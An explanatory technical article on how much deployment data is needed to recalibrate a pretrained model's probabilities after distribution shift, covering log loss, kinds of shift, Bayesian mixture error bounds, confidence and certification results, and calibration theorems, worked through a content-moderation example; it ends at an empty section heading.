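# How much deployment data it takes to calibrate a pretrained model after distribution shift

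## Predictive distributions, calibration and distribution shift

A pretrained model has learned from a large body of data before anyone uses it for a particular task. Many such models output probabilities. For example, a language model assigns one to every possible next word, and a medical classifier assigns one to the presence of a disease. These probabilities fit the training data. When people use the model on data with a different make-up, which is called distribution shift, the probabilities can be systematically too high or too low. Developers can correct them using deployment data, meaning observations from the setting where the model is in use. How many observations this takes depends on what changed between the two settings and how accurate the corrected probabilities need to be.

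### Predictive distributions and log loss

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible next observations, given the observations so far. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, obtain it by dividing the probability of the sequence with the next observation attached by the probability of the sequence without it. If a model gives probability 0.30 to sequences that open with "yes" and 0.12 to those that open with "yes, yes", then after one "yes" its predictive probability of another is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40.

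Log loss measures the quality of a predictive distribution as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its unit is the nat. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% probability has a loss of −ln 0.20 = 1.61 nats if the event happens and −ln 0.80 = 0.22 nats if it does not. Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as 4.61 nats when an event given 1% occurs and an infinite loss when an event given probability zero occurs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses average log loss, under the name cross-entropy, as the training loss for classifiers.

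No forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the extra log loss to expect from predicting with one distribution when another is true. For true probabilities p and predicted probabilities q, it is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the possible outcomes. If an event happens 35% of the time and the forecaster always says 20%, the divergence is 0.35 ln(0.35/0.20) + 0.65 ln(0.65/0.80) = 0.061 nats per observation. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the divergence, so saying 35% when the truth is 20% gives 0.054 nats instead.

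### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns 1,000 patients a 10% probability of cancer. About 100 of them should have it. Perfect calibration requires the same match at every probability the model outputs.

Calibration is useful because people act on probabilities. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If this person knows the true probability of rain, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 10%. If they have only a calibrated forecast, the best rule is still to carry it whenever the forecast is at least 10%. Simeone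 (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, adds that the rule is optimal on average over cases, and that a better-informed person might act differently in any single case.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that calibration is strictly weaker than knowing the true probability of each case. The standard example is a forecaster who always predicts the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. If it rains on 20% of days and the forecast is always 20%, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 20% of the days given that forecast. But the forecast is the same on rainy and dry days, so it distinguishes them no better than chance. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, call this the climatological forecast and judge it useless for guiding decisions.

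A calibration measure can score an uninformative forecaster better than one who states the true probabilities. Expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Suppose a forecaster states the true probability of rain each day, and it is slightly different every time, such as 0.41 one day and 0.43 the next. Each stated probability is then compared with a single outcome, rain or no rain, so the gap is large even though the forecasts are correct. A forecaster who states the long-run average every day has a small gap, because that one number is compared with the frequency of rain over all the days. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds the same misranking under all the earlier calibration measures it considers. Log loss does not have this defect in expectation, which is one reason to report it alongside calibration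 error.

### One change of event rate, three kinds of shift

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's guide to fast decision models, gives a worked example of a model that estimates whether a social media post is unsafe. The share of unsafe posts rises from 20% in the training data to 35% in deployment.

The simplest version of the model ignores the post and always outputs 20%, which leads to the extra log loss of 0.061 nats per post calculated above. A slightly more complex version sorts posts by their wording. Of every 100 training posts, 20 had suspicious wording and 12 of those were unsafe, so the model outputs 60% for these posts. The other 80 had ordinary wording and 8 of those were unsafe, so it outputs 10% for them. Both versions are equally well calibrated on the training distribution, but the second has an average log loss of 0.39 nats there,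 compared with 0.50 for the first.

At least three different changes can raise the overall rate to 35%, so the new rate alone is not enough to determine what has gone wrong with the 60% and the 10%.

| Setting | Posts scored 60% | Unsafe among posts scored 60% | Unsafe among posts scored 10% | Unsafe overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
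| Label shift | 27.5% | 76% | 19% | 35% |
| Changed relation | 20% | 75% | 25% | 35% |

Under covariate shift only the mix of inputs changes. Suspicious wording has become more common, but a post with given wording is as likely to be unsafe as before. Both scores remain correct and the model needs no repair. (Real models are less lucky, since new inputs may look like nothing in the training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then tested on cartoons.)

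Label shift is a change only in how often each answer occurs. Unsafe posts look the same as before, and so do safe ones, but a larger share of posts are unsafe. Of 1,000 deployment posts, 350 are unsafe, and 60% of those, or 210, have suspicious wording. Of the 650 safe posts, 10%, or 65, have it too. A post with suspicious wording, which the model scores at 60%, is therefore unsafe with probability 210 / 275 = 76%. By Bayes' rule, the same correction works for any score if its odds are multiplied by (0.35/0.20) / (0.65/0.80), or 2.15. Flores and colleagues use this adjustment for clinical models trained at one disease prevalence and used in hospitals with another, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the version for more than two answers.

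Roitman tabulates the effect of the shift on scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80%, whose observed rates rise to 35, 59, 76 and 90%, and reports that the expected calibration error rises from 0.01 to 0.15. The rates agree with Bayes' rule. But the 0.15 comes from weighting the four scores equally, which would put the average score at 50%, well above the event rate in either setting. With the two-score model used here, the error is 0.11, which is still enough to cause bad decisions. If reviewing a safe post incurs a loss of 0.15 and missing an unsafe one a loss of 0.85, reviewers should check every post with more than a 15% chance of being unsafe. After the shift, they will skip posts scored 10%, although 19% of those are unsafe.

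*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a similar medical case. A pneumonia predictor trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease suddenly flags 5% of them in January. The paper suggests that the true rate is probably even higher, because a model that still assumes the old base rate underestimates the probability of disease when it is unsure. The moderation model also underestimates, with its average score rising only from 20% to about 24% while the true rate rises to 35%.

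The last row of the table shows concept shift, where the relation between input and answer has itself changed, perhaps because the platform rewrote its rules on what is unsafe. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the three shifts as changes to different factors of the joint distribution of input x and answer y. Covariate shift changes p(x) in the factorisation p(x) p(y|x), and concept shift changes p(y|x). Label shift changes p(y) in the other factorisation, p(x|y) p(y). Real shifts can mix the three. As a rule of thumb, *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming label shift where the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift where the input causes the answer.

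Some such assumption is unavoidable when the deployment data have no labels (correct answers). The concept shift in the table leaves the share of posts scored 60% at 20%, as in training, so unlabelled posts give no sign of it. If that share rises to 27.5%, the unsafe rate is 35% under label shift but about 24% under covariate shift, and we can't tell which is right from unlabelled posts, however many we have.

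### Conditioning on the data or correcting the output

Deployment data can improve a model's predictions in two ways. First, the model can condition on the data, which updates its predictive distribution. Users of a language model can do this by writing observations into the prompt as in-context examples, which change its predictions without changing its weights. Second, an engineer can recalibrate the output probabilities without changing the model, by fitting a function that maps each probability to a corrected one, such as 60% to 76%.

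Recalibration usually fits only a few parameters, often just one or two. This kind of correction gives posts with the same original score the same corrected score, so it cannot help the model tell them apart. Conditioning on deployment data could, for instance if a new slang term turns out to mark unsafe posts, provided the model initially gave that possibility some probability.

A model class is the set of candidate distributions that a predictor weighs against one another. A Bayesian mixture averages the candidates' predictions, and a candidate's prior weight is its share of that average before any deployment data arrive. For example, a class might have two candidates, "20% of posts are unsafe" with prior weight 0.9 and "35% of posts are unsafe" with prior weight 0.1. The mixture's first prediction is then 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 21.5%. If the first post is unsafe, Bayes' rule multiplies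 each weight by the probability of an unsafe post under that candidate, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are 0.84 and 0.16, and the next prediction is 22.4%.

A class is well-specified if it contains the true distribution, as the class here does, and misspecified otherwise. For example, a class whose members are 10%, 20% and 30% does not contain the true rate of 35%. Its closest member, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, is 30%, with a divergence of 0.006 nats per post. That gap is small, but more posts will not close it. A class of fixed rates is also misspecified if the true rate changes from day to day, however finely spaced its members are.

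Rathmanner and Hutter point out that prior weights must sum to one, so each candidate added to the class takes weight from the rest, possibly including the true one. They advise using the smallest class that still contains the truth. This is hard to do without knowing the truth, and Simeone treats the choice of a class as a bias that carries over to any decision based on that class.

### What "enough data" can mean

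Calibration on average is nearly trivial to achieve, since it only requires estimating the new base rate and predicting it for every post. This discards everything the model learned about wording, so a useful standard must require more. The standards in the literature differ enough that the same predictor can meet one and fail another.

The theory of Bayesian mixtures is mostly about total error, which is the expected excess over the true distribution's log loss (or a similar distance), summed over all predictions. For the model that always outputs 20%, total error grows without limit, by 61 nats every 1,000 posts. For a mixture that contains the true distribution, total error is bounded, and the bound depends on the prior weight of that distribution.

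A user on a particular day cares more about the next prediction than about the total error. If the ceiling on total error is 3 nats, the expected excess can be above 0.01 nats on at most 300 predictions, because 300 × 0.01 = 3. These need not be the first 300. Some may come late, for example when a new kind of post turns up. The ceiling on the total can also be large when little error remains. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* has an example in which the data are as complex as one random picture, and the standard ceiling on the number of errors is 3 × 2²¹, about six million. After some data have come in, the remaining error depends on how much there is still to learn, which is close to nothing for a predictor that has already seen the picture.

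Both of these are averages over the data that might have arrived. Someone who must sign off on a deployment may instead want a stated confidence, such as a 95% chance that the estimated rate of unsafe posts is within five points of the true rate. With n labelled posts, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.35 × 0.65 / n), and setting two standard errors equal to 0.05 gives about 360 posts. Halving the margin takes four times the data. For a margin of one point, *Dive into Deep Learning* gives 10,000 examples in the worst case, a rate near 50%, and roughly 15,000 with a bound that is valid at any sample size. The difference between an average and a stated confidence matters in practice. Simeone observes that when an agent uses the average payoff in its data to forecast what an action will earn, the true figure is lower than the forecast about half the time, however large the sample.

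The strictest of the usual calibration requirements is small error in every subgroup. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for a small group of patients with a certain medical history, whose doctors would be wrong to rely on it. Suppose a model outputs 20% for everyone, while the true rate is 18% in nine-tenths of the population and 38% in the remaining tenth. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 20%, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, and a check on the whole population would miss the error in the smaller group. Estimating that group's rate within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 380 labelled cases from the group, or about 3,800 sampled at random from the whole population.

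## The error bound for a Bayesian mixture that contains the true distribution

If the true distribution is one of the candidates in a Bayesian mixture and has prior weight w, the mixture's total expected log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by at most ln(1/w) nats, however many predictions it makes. Ray Solomonoff proved this for binary outcomes in 1978, and Marcus Hutter later extended it to any finite set of outcomes. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter assumes nothing about the structure of the candidates, so observations can depend on one another and probabilities can change over time, as long as one candidate describes how.

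### Where ln(1/w) comes from

The mixture's probability for a sequence of observations is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities for it. No term in that average is negative, so the average is at least as large as the true distribution's term. The mixture therefore gives every sequence at least w times its true probability, where w is the true distribution's weight.

Suppose the moderation class has two candidates, a 20% rate of unsafe posts with prior weight 0.9 and a 35% rate with prior weight 0.1, and the true rate is 35%. The sequence "unsafe, unsafe, safe" has probability 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.080 under the true rate and 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.032 under the other. The mixture gives it probability 0.9 × 0.032 + 0.1 × 0.080 = 0.037, well above the lower bound of 0.1 × 0.080 = 0.008.

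This floor puts a limit on the mixture's log loss. The probability of a sequence is the product of the predictive probabilities along it, so the log losses of the individual predictions add up to the negative log of the sequence's probability. If μ(x) is the true probability of a sequence x and ξ(x) is the mixture's, then the mixture's total log loss minus that of the true distribution is ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)). Since ξ(x) is at least w μ(x), this difference is at most ln(1/w). For the three posts above, the difference is 0.77 nats and the limit is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

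Finally, average over the sequences that the true distribution generates. Given the observations so far, the expected excess on the next prediction is the KL divergence of the mixture's predictive distribution from the true one. Adding up these divergences, with dₜ for the one at prediction t, gives

E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[dₙ] = E[ln(μ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ ln(1/w).

The right side of the bound does not depend on the number of predictions n. A KL divergence is never negative, so good predictions cannot offset bad ones. The model that always outputs 20% exceeds the mixture's total error bound of 2.30 nats after 38 posts.

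The bound of ln(1/w) cannot be lowered in general. In an example adapted from Hutter, a mixture gives equal weight to 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), each of which generates a different string of 20 yes/no answers with certainty. At every step, half of the remaining candidates predict "yes", so the mixture's forecast is 50% while the true probability is 0 or 100%. Each step adds ln 2 nats of error, and the total of 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats equals ln(1/w) exactly. Any predictor that commits to "yes" or "no" at each step gets all 20 wrong on one of the strings.

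Solomonoff's mixture contains every distribution that a program can compute. It gives each distribution a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that distribution, so the error bound is about K ln 2 nats. A prior weight of one in a million corresponds to a program of about 20 bits. No computer can evaluate this mixture exactly, so it is more a benchmark than a method.

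A class with a continuous range of rates needs a slightly different calculation, because no single rate has a positive weight. If the prior is uniform over all rates between 0 and 1, the mixture assigns a sequence of n posts, r of them unsafe, a probability of 1/(n + 1) divided by the number of sequences with r unsafe posts. Under any fixed rate those sequences are equally likely, so none of them can have a probability above 1 divided by their number. The ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore at most n + 1, and the excess log loss is at most ln(n + 1), or 6.9 nats over 1,000 posts and 13.8 over a million. Hutter finds the same logarithmic growth for smooth families of distributions, because n observations determine a parameter to a precision of about 1/√n, and describing a number more precisely takes more bits.

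### How many forecasts can be badly off

For a yes/no event with true probability p and forecast q, the KL divergence is at least 2(p − q)² nats. A forecast that is off by 0.1 or more therefore adds at least 0.02 nats to the total KL divergence. If the true distribution has a prior weight of one in a million, the expected total is at most ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.82 nats, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most 13.82 / 0.02, or about 691.

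| Prior weight of the true distribution | Ceiling on total error (nats) | Expected forecasts off by 0.1 or more | Expected forecasts off by 0.05 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | at most 115 | at most 461 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | at most 345 | at most 1,382 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | at most 691 | at most 2,763 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | at most 1,382 | at most 5,526 |

Lowering the true distribution's prior weight from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the count, while halving the tolerance quadruples it. This weakens the case for Rathmanner and Hutter's advice to use the smallest class that still contains the truth. Making a class of equally weighted candidates a thousand times larger adds 6.9 nats to the bound, which may be worth accepting to make sure that the class contains the truth.

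A simple example comes close to the figure of 691. Suppose the true rate is 60% and has a prior weight of one in a million, with the remaining weight on a single alternative of 50%. Each observation adds about 0.02 nats of evidence for 60% on average, so overcoming the prior odds takes about 690 observations. The forecast stays near 50% for most of that time.

The bound controls only absolute errors, and relative errors can grow. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives an example where the true probability of an event on day t is 1/(2t³) and a rival distribution in the mixture assigns it 1/(2t²). As long as the event does not happen, the data never rule out the rival, and the mixture's forecast becomes too high by a factor that grows in proportion to t. This difference might matter to an insurer, but it barely affects the log loss because both probabilities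 are so small.

The same paper uses this bound to limit the extra loss from acting on the mixture's forecasts. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who acts on the true probabilities, with each single loss between 0 and 1, and let D be the mixture's total expected KL divergence. Someone who acts on the mixture's forecasts has an expected loss at most D + √(4LD + D²) higher. With the earlier moderation losses (0.15 for reviewing a safe post, 0.85 for missing an unsafe one) and a true rate of 35% for every post, the best policy is to review every post, at an expected loss of 0.0975 each. Over 10,000 posts, L is 975, and with D = 13.8 the extra loss is at most 246, or 25% of L. Over a million posts with the same D, it is at most 2.4% of L.

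A much tighter limit holds for this decision. The mixture leads to a wrong decision only when its forecast falls below 15%, and any such forecast has a KL divergence of at least 0.122 nats from a true probability of 35%. The expected number of wrong decisions is therefore at most 113. Each one adds 0.20 to the loss, so the expected total extra loss stays below 23 however many posts arrive. Hutter proves a similar finite limit on the number of extra wrong guesses when the true probability stays a fixed distance from the point where the best guess changes. All these results assume that the correct answer arrives whatever the decision was, but a moderation team usually never learns whether a post it skipped was unsafe.

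### When the errors happen

The derivation doesn't limit how late the errors can occur. Suppose one candidate, with prior weight 0.9, has a 20% rate of unsafe posts forever. The true candidate, with prior weight 0.1, has a 20% rate for the first million posts and 35% after that. Both give identical probabilities for the first million posts, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their weights, and every forecast matches the true probability. On the next post, the forecast is 21.5% and the true probability is 35%. The total error still stays under 2.30 nats, but all of it comes after the millionth post, and the data collected before then don't reduce it.

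For data with a fixed rate, we can make statements about a particular time, such as the standard error after n posts, but *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that no useful statement of this kind exists for Solomonoff's mixture. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, after n observations that were all ones, the mixture's probability for a zero is roughly 2 to the power −K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number n. This probability is tiny after either 982,093 or 1,000,000 ones, but it is higher after 1,000,000 because a distribution that changes at a round number has a shorter program.

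The theorem also bounds the remaining error at any point during deployment, because the mixture is still a Bayesian mixture with its current weights as the prior weights. The expected future error is at most ln(1/v), where v is the current weight of the true distribution. If the evidence has raised that weight from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected future error is at most 0.11 nats. In the example with the late change, the weight is still 0.1 after a million posts, so the bound is still 2.30 nats. A user who does not know which candidate is true cannot calculate this bound, because they do not know which weight to use.

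### How far an unlucky run can exceed the average

The ln(1/w) ceiling applies to the average KL divergence, so a single deployment may exceed it. Markov's inequality gives the crudest guarantee for a single deployment, since it implies that a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its mean with probability at most 5%. For a prior weight of one in a million, the total KL divergence is therefore at most 276 nats with 95% confidence.

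*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves a much stronger bound for a different measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance. This is the sum over outcomes of (√p − √q)², where p is the true probability of the outcome and q is the forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total over all predictions is at most ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ). When w is one in a million, this bound is 19.8 with 95% confidence and 27.6 with 99.9%. A yes/no forecast that is off by 0.1 has a squared Hellinger distance of at least 0.01, so at most about 1,980 forecasts are that far off with 95% confidence, or about 2,760 with 99.9%.

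Their proof adapts a construction by Vladimir Vovk. It introduces a third predictor, whose predictive probabilities are proportional to √(pq). Before rescaling, these sum to at most e^(−h/2), where h is the squared Hellinger distance at that step, so rescaling multiplies each by at least e^(h/2). The mixture gives any sequence x at least w times its true probability μ(x). Multiplying over the steps of x therefore shows that the third predictor gives x a probability of at least √w · μ(x) · e^(H/2), where H is the total of the distances. The third predictor's probabilities for all sequences of a given length sum to one, so the average of e^(H/2) under the true distribution is at most 1/√w. Applying Markov's inequality to e^(H/2) gives the result. Because the exponential grows so fast, H can rarely be much above ln(1/w).

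*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2018) gives the corresponding bound for KL divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)). When w is one in a million, this is 228 nats at 95% confidence, only slightly below the 276 given by Markov's inequality. At 99.9% confidence it is about 507 nats, while Markov's inequality gives almost 14,000. The proof divides the sequence into phases, each ending when the error within it exceeds e times the bound on expected error that held at its start. By Markov's inequality, a phase ends with probability at most 1/e, so a long series of phases is very unlikely.

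This bound contains a product of two logarithms of 1/δ, for a reason that an example with two equally weighted candidates shows. The true candidate is a fair coin, and the other is a coin that always lands heads. The expected total error is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. But with probability 1/1,024, the first ten flips are all heads. The weight of the fair coin then drops to 1/1,025, and the mixture gives tails a probability of 0.05% when the true probability is 50%. The next prediction has a KL divergence of 3.1 nats, which brings the total for the first eleven to 16.4. Every further head halves the probability of the run and adds about 0.35 nats to the divergence of the following prediction, so the total grows with the square of the run's length. Apart from constant factors, this bound on KL divergence cannot be improved. The squared Hellinger distance cannot exceed 2 on any one prediction,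 so overconfidence after an unlucky run adds much less to its total.

### Certifying that the forecasts are right

Only someone who knows the true distribution could measure the errors that these theorems limit. A user would like a number that the data themselves provide, such as "the current forecast is within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence". Lattimore and colleagues construct one. For candidates with equal prior weights, it works as follows:

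1. Keep a list of plausible candidates, and drop a candidate once the observations so far are less than δ times as probable under it as under the mixture.
2. Compare the mixture's current forecast with the forecast of each candidate still on the list.
3. Report the largest squared Hellinger distance found.

The true distribution stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the reported number is at least as large as the real error.

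The bound now grows with 1/w rather than its logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reported numbers add up to at most (2/w) · (2 ln(1/w) + 5 ln(1/δ) + 3H), where H is the entropy of the prior weights, which equals ln(1/w) when all the weights are equal. For a million equally weighted candidates and 95% confidence, this is about 170 million. The reported number could therefore stay above 0.01, too high to confirm that a forecast is within 0.1, on as many as 17 billion predictions, although the forecasts themselves are off by more than 0.1 on at most about 1,980.

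A contrived class helps explain the gap. It has a million candidates, each of which gives an event a 20% probability on every day but one. Candidate 1 makes the event certain on day 1, candidate 2 on day 2, and so on. If the last candidate is the true one, the mixture's forecasts are almost perfect for 999,999 days, because the one candidate that differs each day holds about a millionth of the weight. But that candidate's earlier forecasts were the same as the true one's, so the data have not ruled it out, and on each of those days the user has to allow for the possibility that the event is certain.

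Lattimore and colleagues point out that the full data requirement arises only in classes like this, where a single candidate departs from the mixture at each step. For a class of fixed rates, they find that their method does about as well as Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent observations, which requires about 740 labelled posts to estimate a rate within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Certification therefore takes much more data when the class includes many candidates that could still surprise the user than when all the candidates differ from one another on every observation.

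The method also applies to a predictor that gives a forecast only when the reported number is below a tolerance ε and otherwise abstains. With K candidates, the number of abstentions is at most proportional to (K/ε) ln(K/δ). These results assume that the true distribution is among the candidates, which the method cannot check.

### From convergence to calibration

If the forecasts approach the true probabilities, they should also become calibrated. Two classical theorems make this connection precise, and both hold with probability one under a distribution that one has to choose carefully.

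David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two forecasters with different priors, P and Q, come to agree as they observe the same data if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines agreement as the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, including events about the whole infinite future, shrinking to zero. This is stronger than agreement on the next observation, but the theorem does not include a rate of convergence. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the forecasters then agree with probability one under Q, and that absolute continuity must hold in both directions for them to agree with probability one under P as well.

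A mixture meets the condition when it gives the true distribution Q a positive weight w, because it then gives every event at least w times its true probability. Two people who are certain of different fixed rates, 20% and 35%, do not meet it and never agree. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary. It is demanding enough that a uniform prior over all rates fails it. If the true rate is exactly 35%, the mixture's next-post forecasts converge to 35%, but the mixture always gives probability zero to the event "the long-run frequency is exactly 35%", which has a true probability of one. This failure is harmless for a user who only needs the next forecast.

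*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a calibration result for a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, learns the outcome, and updates by Bayes' rule. An auditor selects some of the days, using any rule that relies only on what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%" or "all days after a rainy one". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days converge to each other, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution. This happens because, given what the forecaster knows, the difference between outcome and forecast has an expected value of zero each day, so the differences largely cancel out in the long run. Over n selected days, the gap shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

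So far this only describes what forecasters believe about their own calibration. If a mixture gives the true distribution a positive weight w, an event's true probability is at most 1/w times its probability under the mixture. Lasting miscalibration has probability zero under the mixture, so its true probability is also zero. Dawid reaches the same conclusion for models with a parameter that can eventually be learned from the data.

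The factor 1/w also determines how many observations are enough for calibration. Under the mixture's own distribution, the sequential form of Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 2e^(−0.005n) chance that the average forecast on n chosen posts differs from the frequency of unsafe ones by more than five percentage points. Under the true distribution, the chance is at most 1/w times that bound. For a prior weight w of one in a million, the resulting bound falls to 5% at about 3,500 chosen posts, compared with about 740 if the mixture were itself the true distribution. Calibration on a chosen set of posts, including all the errors made while learning, therefore takes about five times as many posts as it would if the true distribution were known.

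Without the assumption that the class contains the true distribution, the error bound is only something the forecaster believes, which Dawid considered a serious problem for Bayesian theory. He imagined daily temperatures that exceed a forecaster's median forecast 80% of the time. The forecaster's own distribution treats whether each temperature exceeds the median as a fair coin flip, so any correction for the pattern would contradict that distribution, however long the pattern lasts. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) similarly argues that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, on its Bayesian reading, concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs.

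Dawid left open whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible data source. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. For any prior, there is a data source that computes the prior's forecast and always sets the true probability to a different value. For example, whenever the forecast is above 50%, the true probability could be one minus the forecast, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. By the argument with the factor w, the prior cannot give this source positive weight. A wider class makes the real data source less likely to be missing, but cannot guarantee that it is included.

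Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, was less troubled. He saw coherence as a mild requirement that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, even if they are wrong about the world. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) adds that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast, a condition that matters in deployment. Without that feedback, a coherent forecaster who regards the events as interchangeable always expects to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent.

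Dawid thought the dilemma was harmless for a statistical system such as a diagnostic program, because its users never regard it as infallible and will modify or discard it once its forecasts clearly conflict with the outcomes. Users of a pretrained model are in the same position. They can recalibrate it from outside when its forecasts do not match the observed frequencies, even if the model's own distribution does not allow for such a correction. However, Dawid warned that the corrected forecasts are not guaranteed to be better calibrated than the original ones.

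## How many observations it takes to tell the right distribution from its rivals

A mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w) nats, but that error may be spread over ten predictions or ten thousand, depending on how fast the observations favour the true distribution over the rival candidates.

### Evidence per observation

Suppose a class has two candidate rates of unsafe posts, 20% and 35%, and 35% is correct. By Bayes' rule, each post multiplies the odds of 35% against 20% by the ratio of the post's probability under each rate, which is 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 for an unsafe post and 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 for a safe one. An unsafe post therefore adds 0.560 nats to the log odds, and a safe one subtracts 0.208. Since 35% of posts are unsafe, the average gain is 0.35 × 0.560 − 0.65 × 0.208 = 0.0609 nats per post. This is the KL divergence again, so the average extra log loss from using the wrong candidate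 equals the average evidence against it.

The number of observations needed is therefore about

(ln(prior odds against the truth) + ln(odds wanted)) / (KL divergence per observation).

If 35% starts with a prior weight of 1%, the odds against it are 99 to 1, a log odds of 4.6 nats. It takes about 4.6 / 0.0609 = 75 posts to reach even odds and 151 to reach 99 to 1 in favour. From a prior weight of one in a million, it takes about 227 and 302 posts. The table repeats the calculation for rivals closer to the truth.

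| Rival to the true rate of 35% | Nats per post | Posts to even odds, from 1% | Posts to 99 to 1, from 1% | Posts to even odds, from one in a million | Posts to 99 to 1, from one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.0609 | 75 | 151 | 227 | 302 |
| 30% | 0.0058 | 795 | 1,590 | 2,390 | 3,180 |
| 34% | 0.00022 | 20,700 | 41,400 | 62,300 | 83,000 |

These figures describe the average log odds, and individual runs vary a lot. Starting from 1%, about one run in seven still favours the 20% candidate after 151 posts. A user needs about 330 posts for a 95% chance of reaching odds of 99 to 1.

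Methods other than Bayes' rule face the same limit. Suppose a moderation team wants an alarm that is sure to go off eventually if the rate is 35%, and has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if the rate is still 20%. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that for independent observations, any such test needs at least ln(1/0.01) / 0.0609 ≈ 76 posts on average when the rate is 35%. Abraham Wald's test stops once the data are 100 times as probable under 35% as under 20%. As the permitted error shrinks, the ratio of the average number of posts it needs to the minimum approaches 1.

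When the test has to rule out a whole set of rates, the one closest to the true rate determines the minimum number of posts. Ruling out every rate up to 30% takes at least 796 posts on average. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the true rate can be arbitrarily close to the set, the minimum also includes an extra factor of about ln ln(1/KL) along some sequences of ever closer rates. That factor grows extremely slowly, so the divergence matters far more.

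### Close rivals and crowds of rivals

Telling 35% from 34% takes about 270 times as many posts as telling 35% from 20%, but a user has little reason to wait, because the forecast is at most one percentage point off in the meantime. Predicting 34% for all 62,300 posts adds about 13.8 nats of log loss in total, the same as predicting 20% for 227 posts. A rival that takes longer to rule out adds proportionally less error per prediction, so the limit on total error doesn't depend on how similar the candidates are.

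The forecast can therefore be good long before the evidence identifies the true distribution. Suppose the true rate is 35%, and the class gives 20% a prior weight of 0.90, 34% a weight of 0.09 and 35% a weight of 0.01. In a typical run, the weight on 20% falls to about 1% after 110 posts, which brings the forecast to about 34%. The weight on 35% does not overtake the weight on 34% until about 9,900 posts. The relevant number for calibration is 110 posts.

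With many rivals, comparing the truth with each one separately gives too low a count. In the earlier example, 2²⁰ candidates each generate a different string of 20 yes/no answers. Any particular rival will probably be ruled out by a wrong prediction within the first two answers, but each answer rules out only half of the remaining candidates, so it takes all 20 to isolate the right one. The formula is still correct if the rivals are treated as a single forecaster that averages their predictions by weight. Here that forecaster always gives a probability of 50%, so the divergence from the truth is ln 2 (0.693) nats per answer, and the formula gives 13.86 / 0.693 = 20 answers.

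### Recognising a task from a prompt

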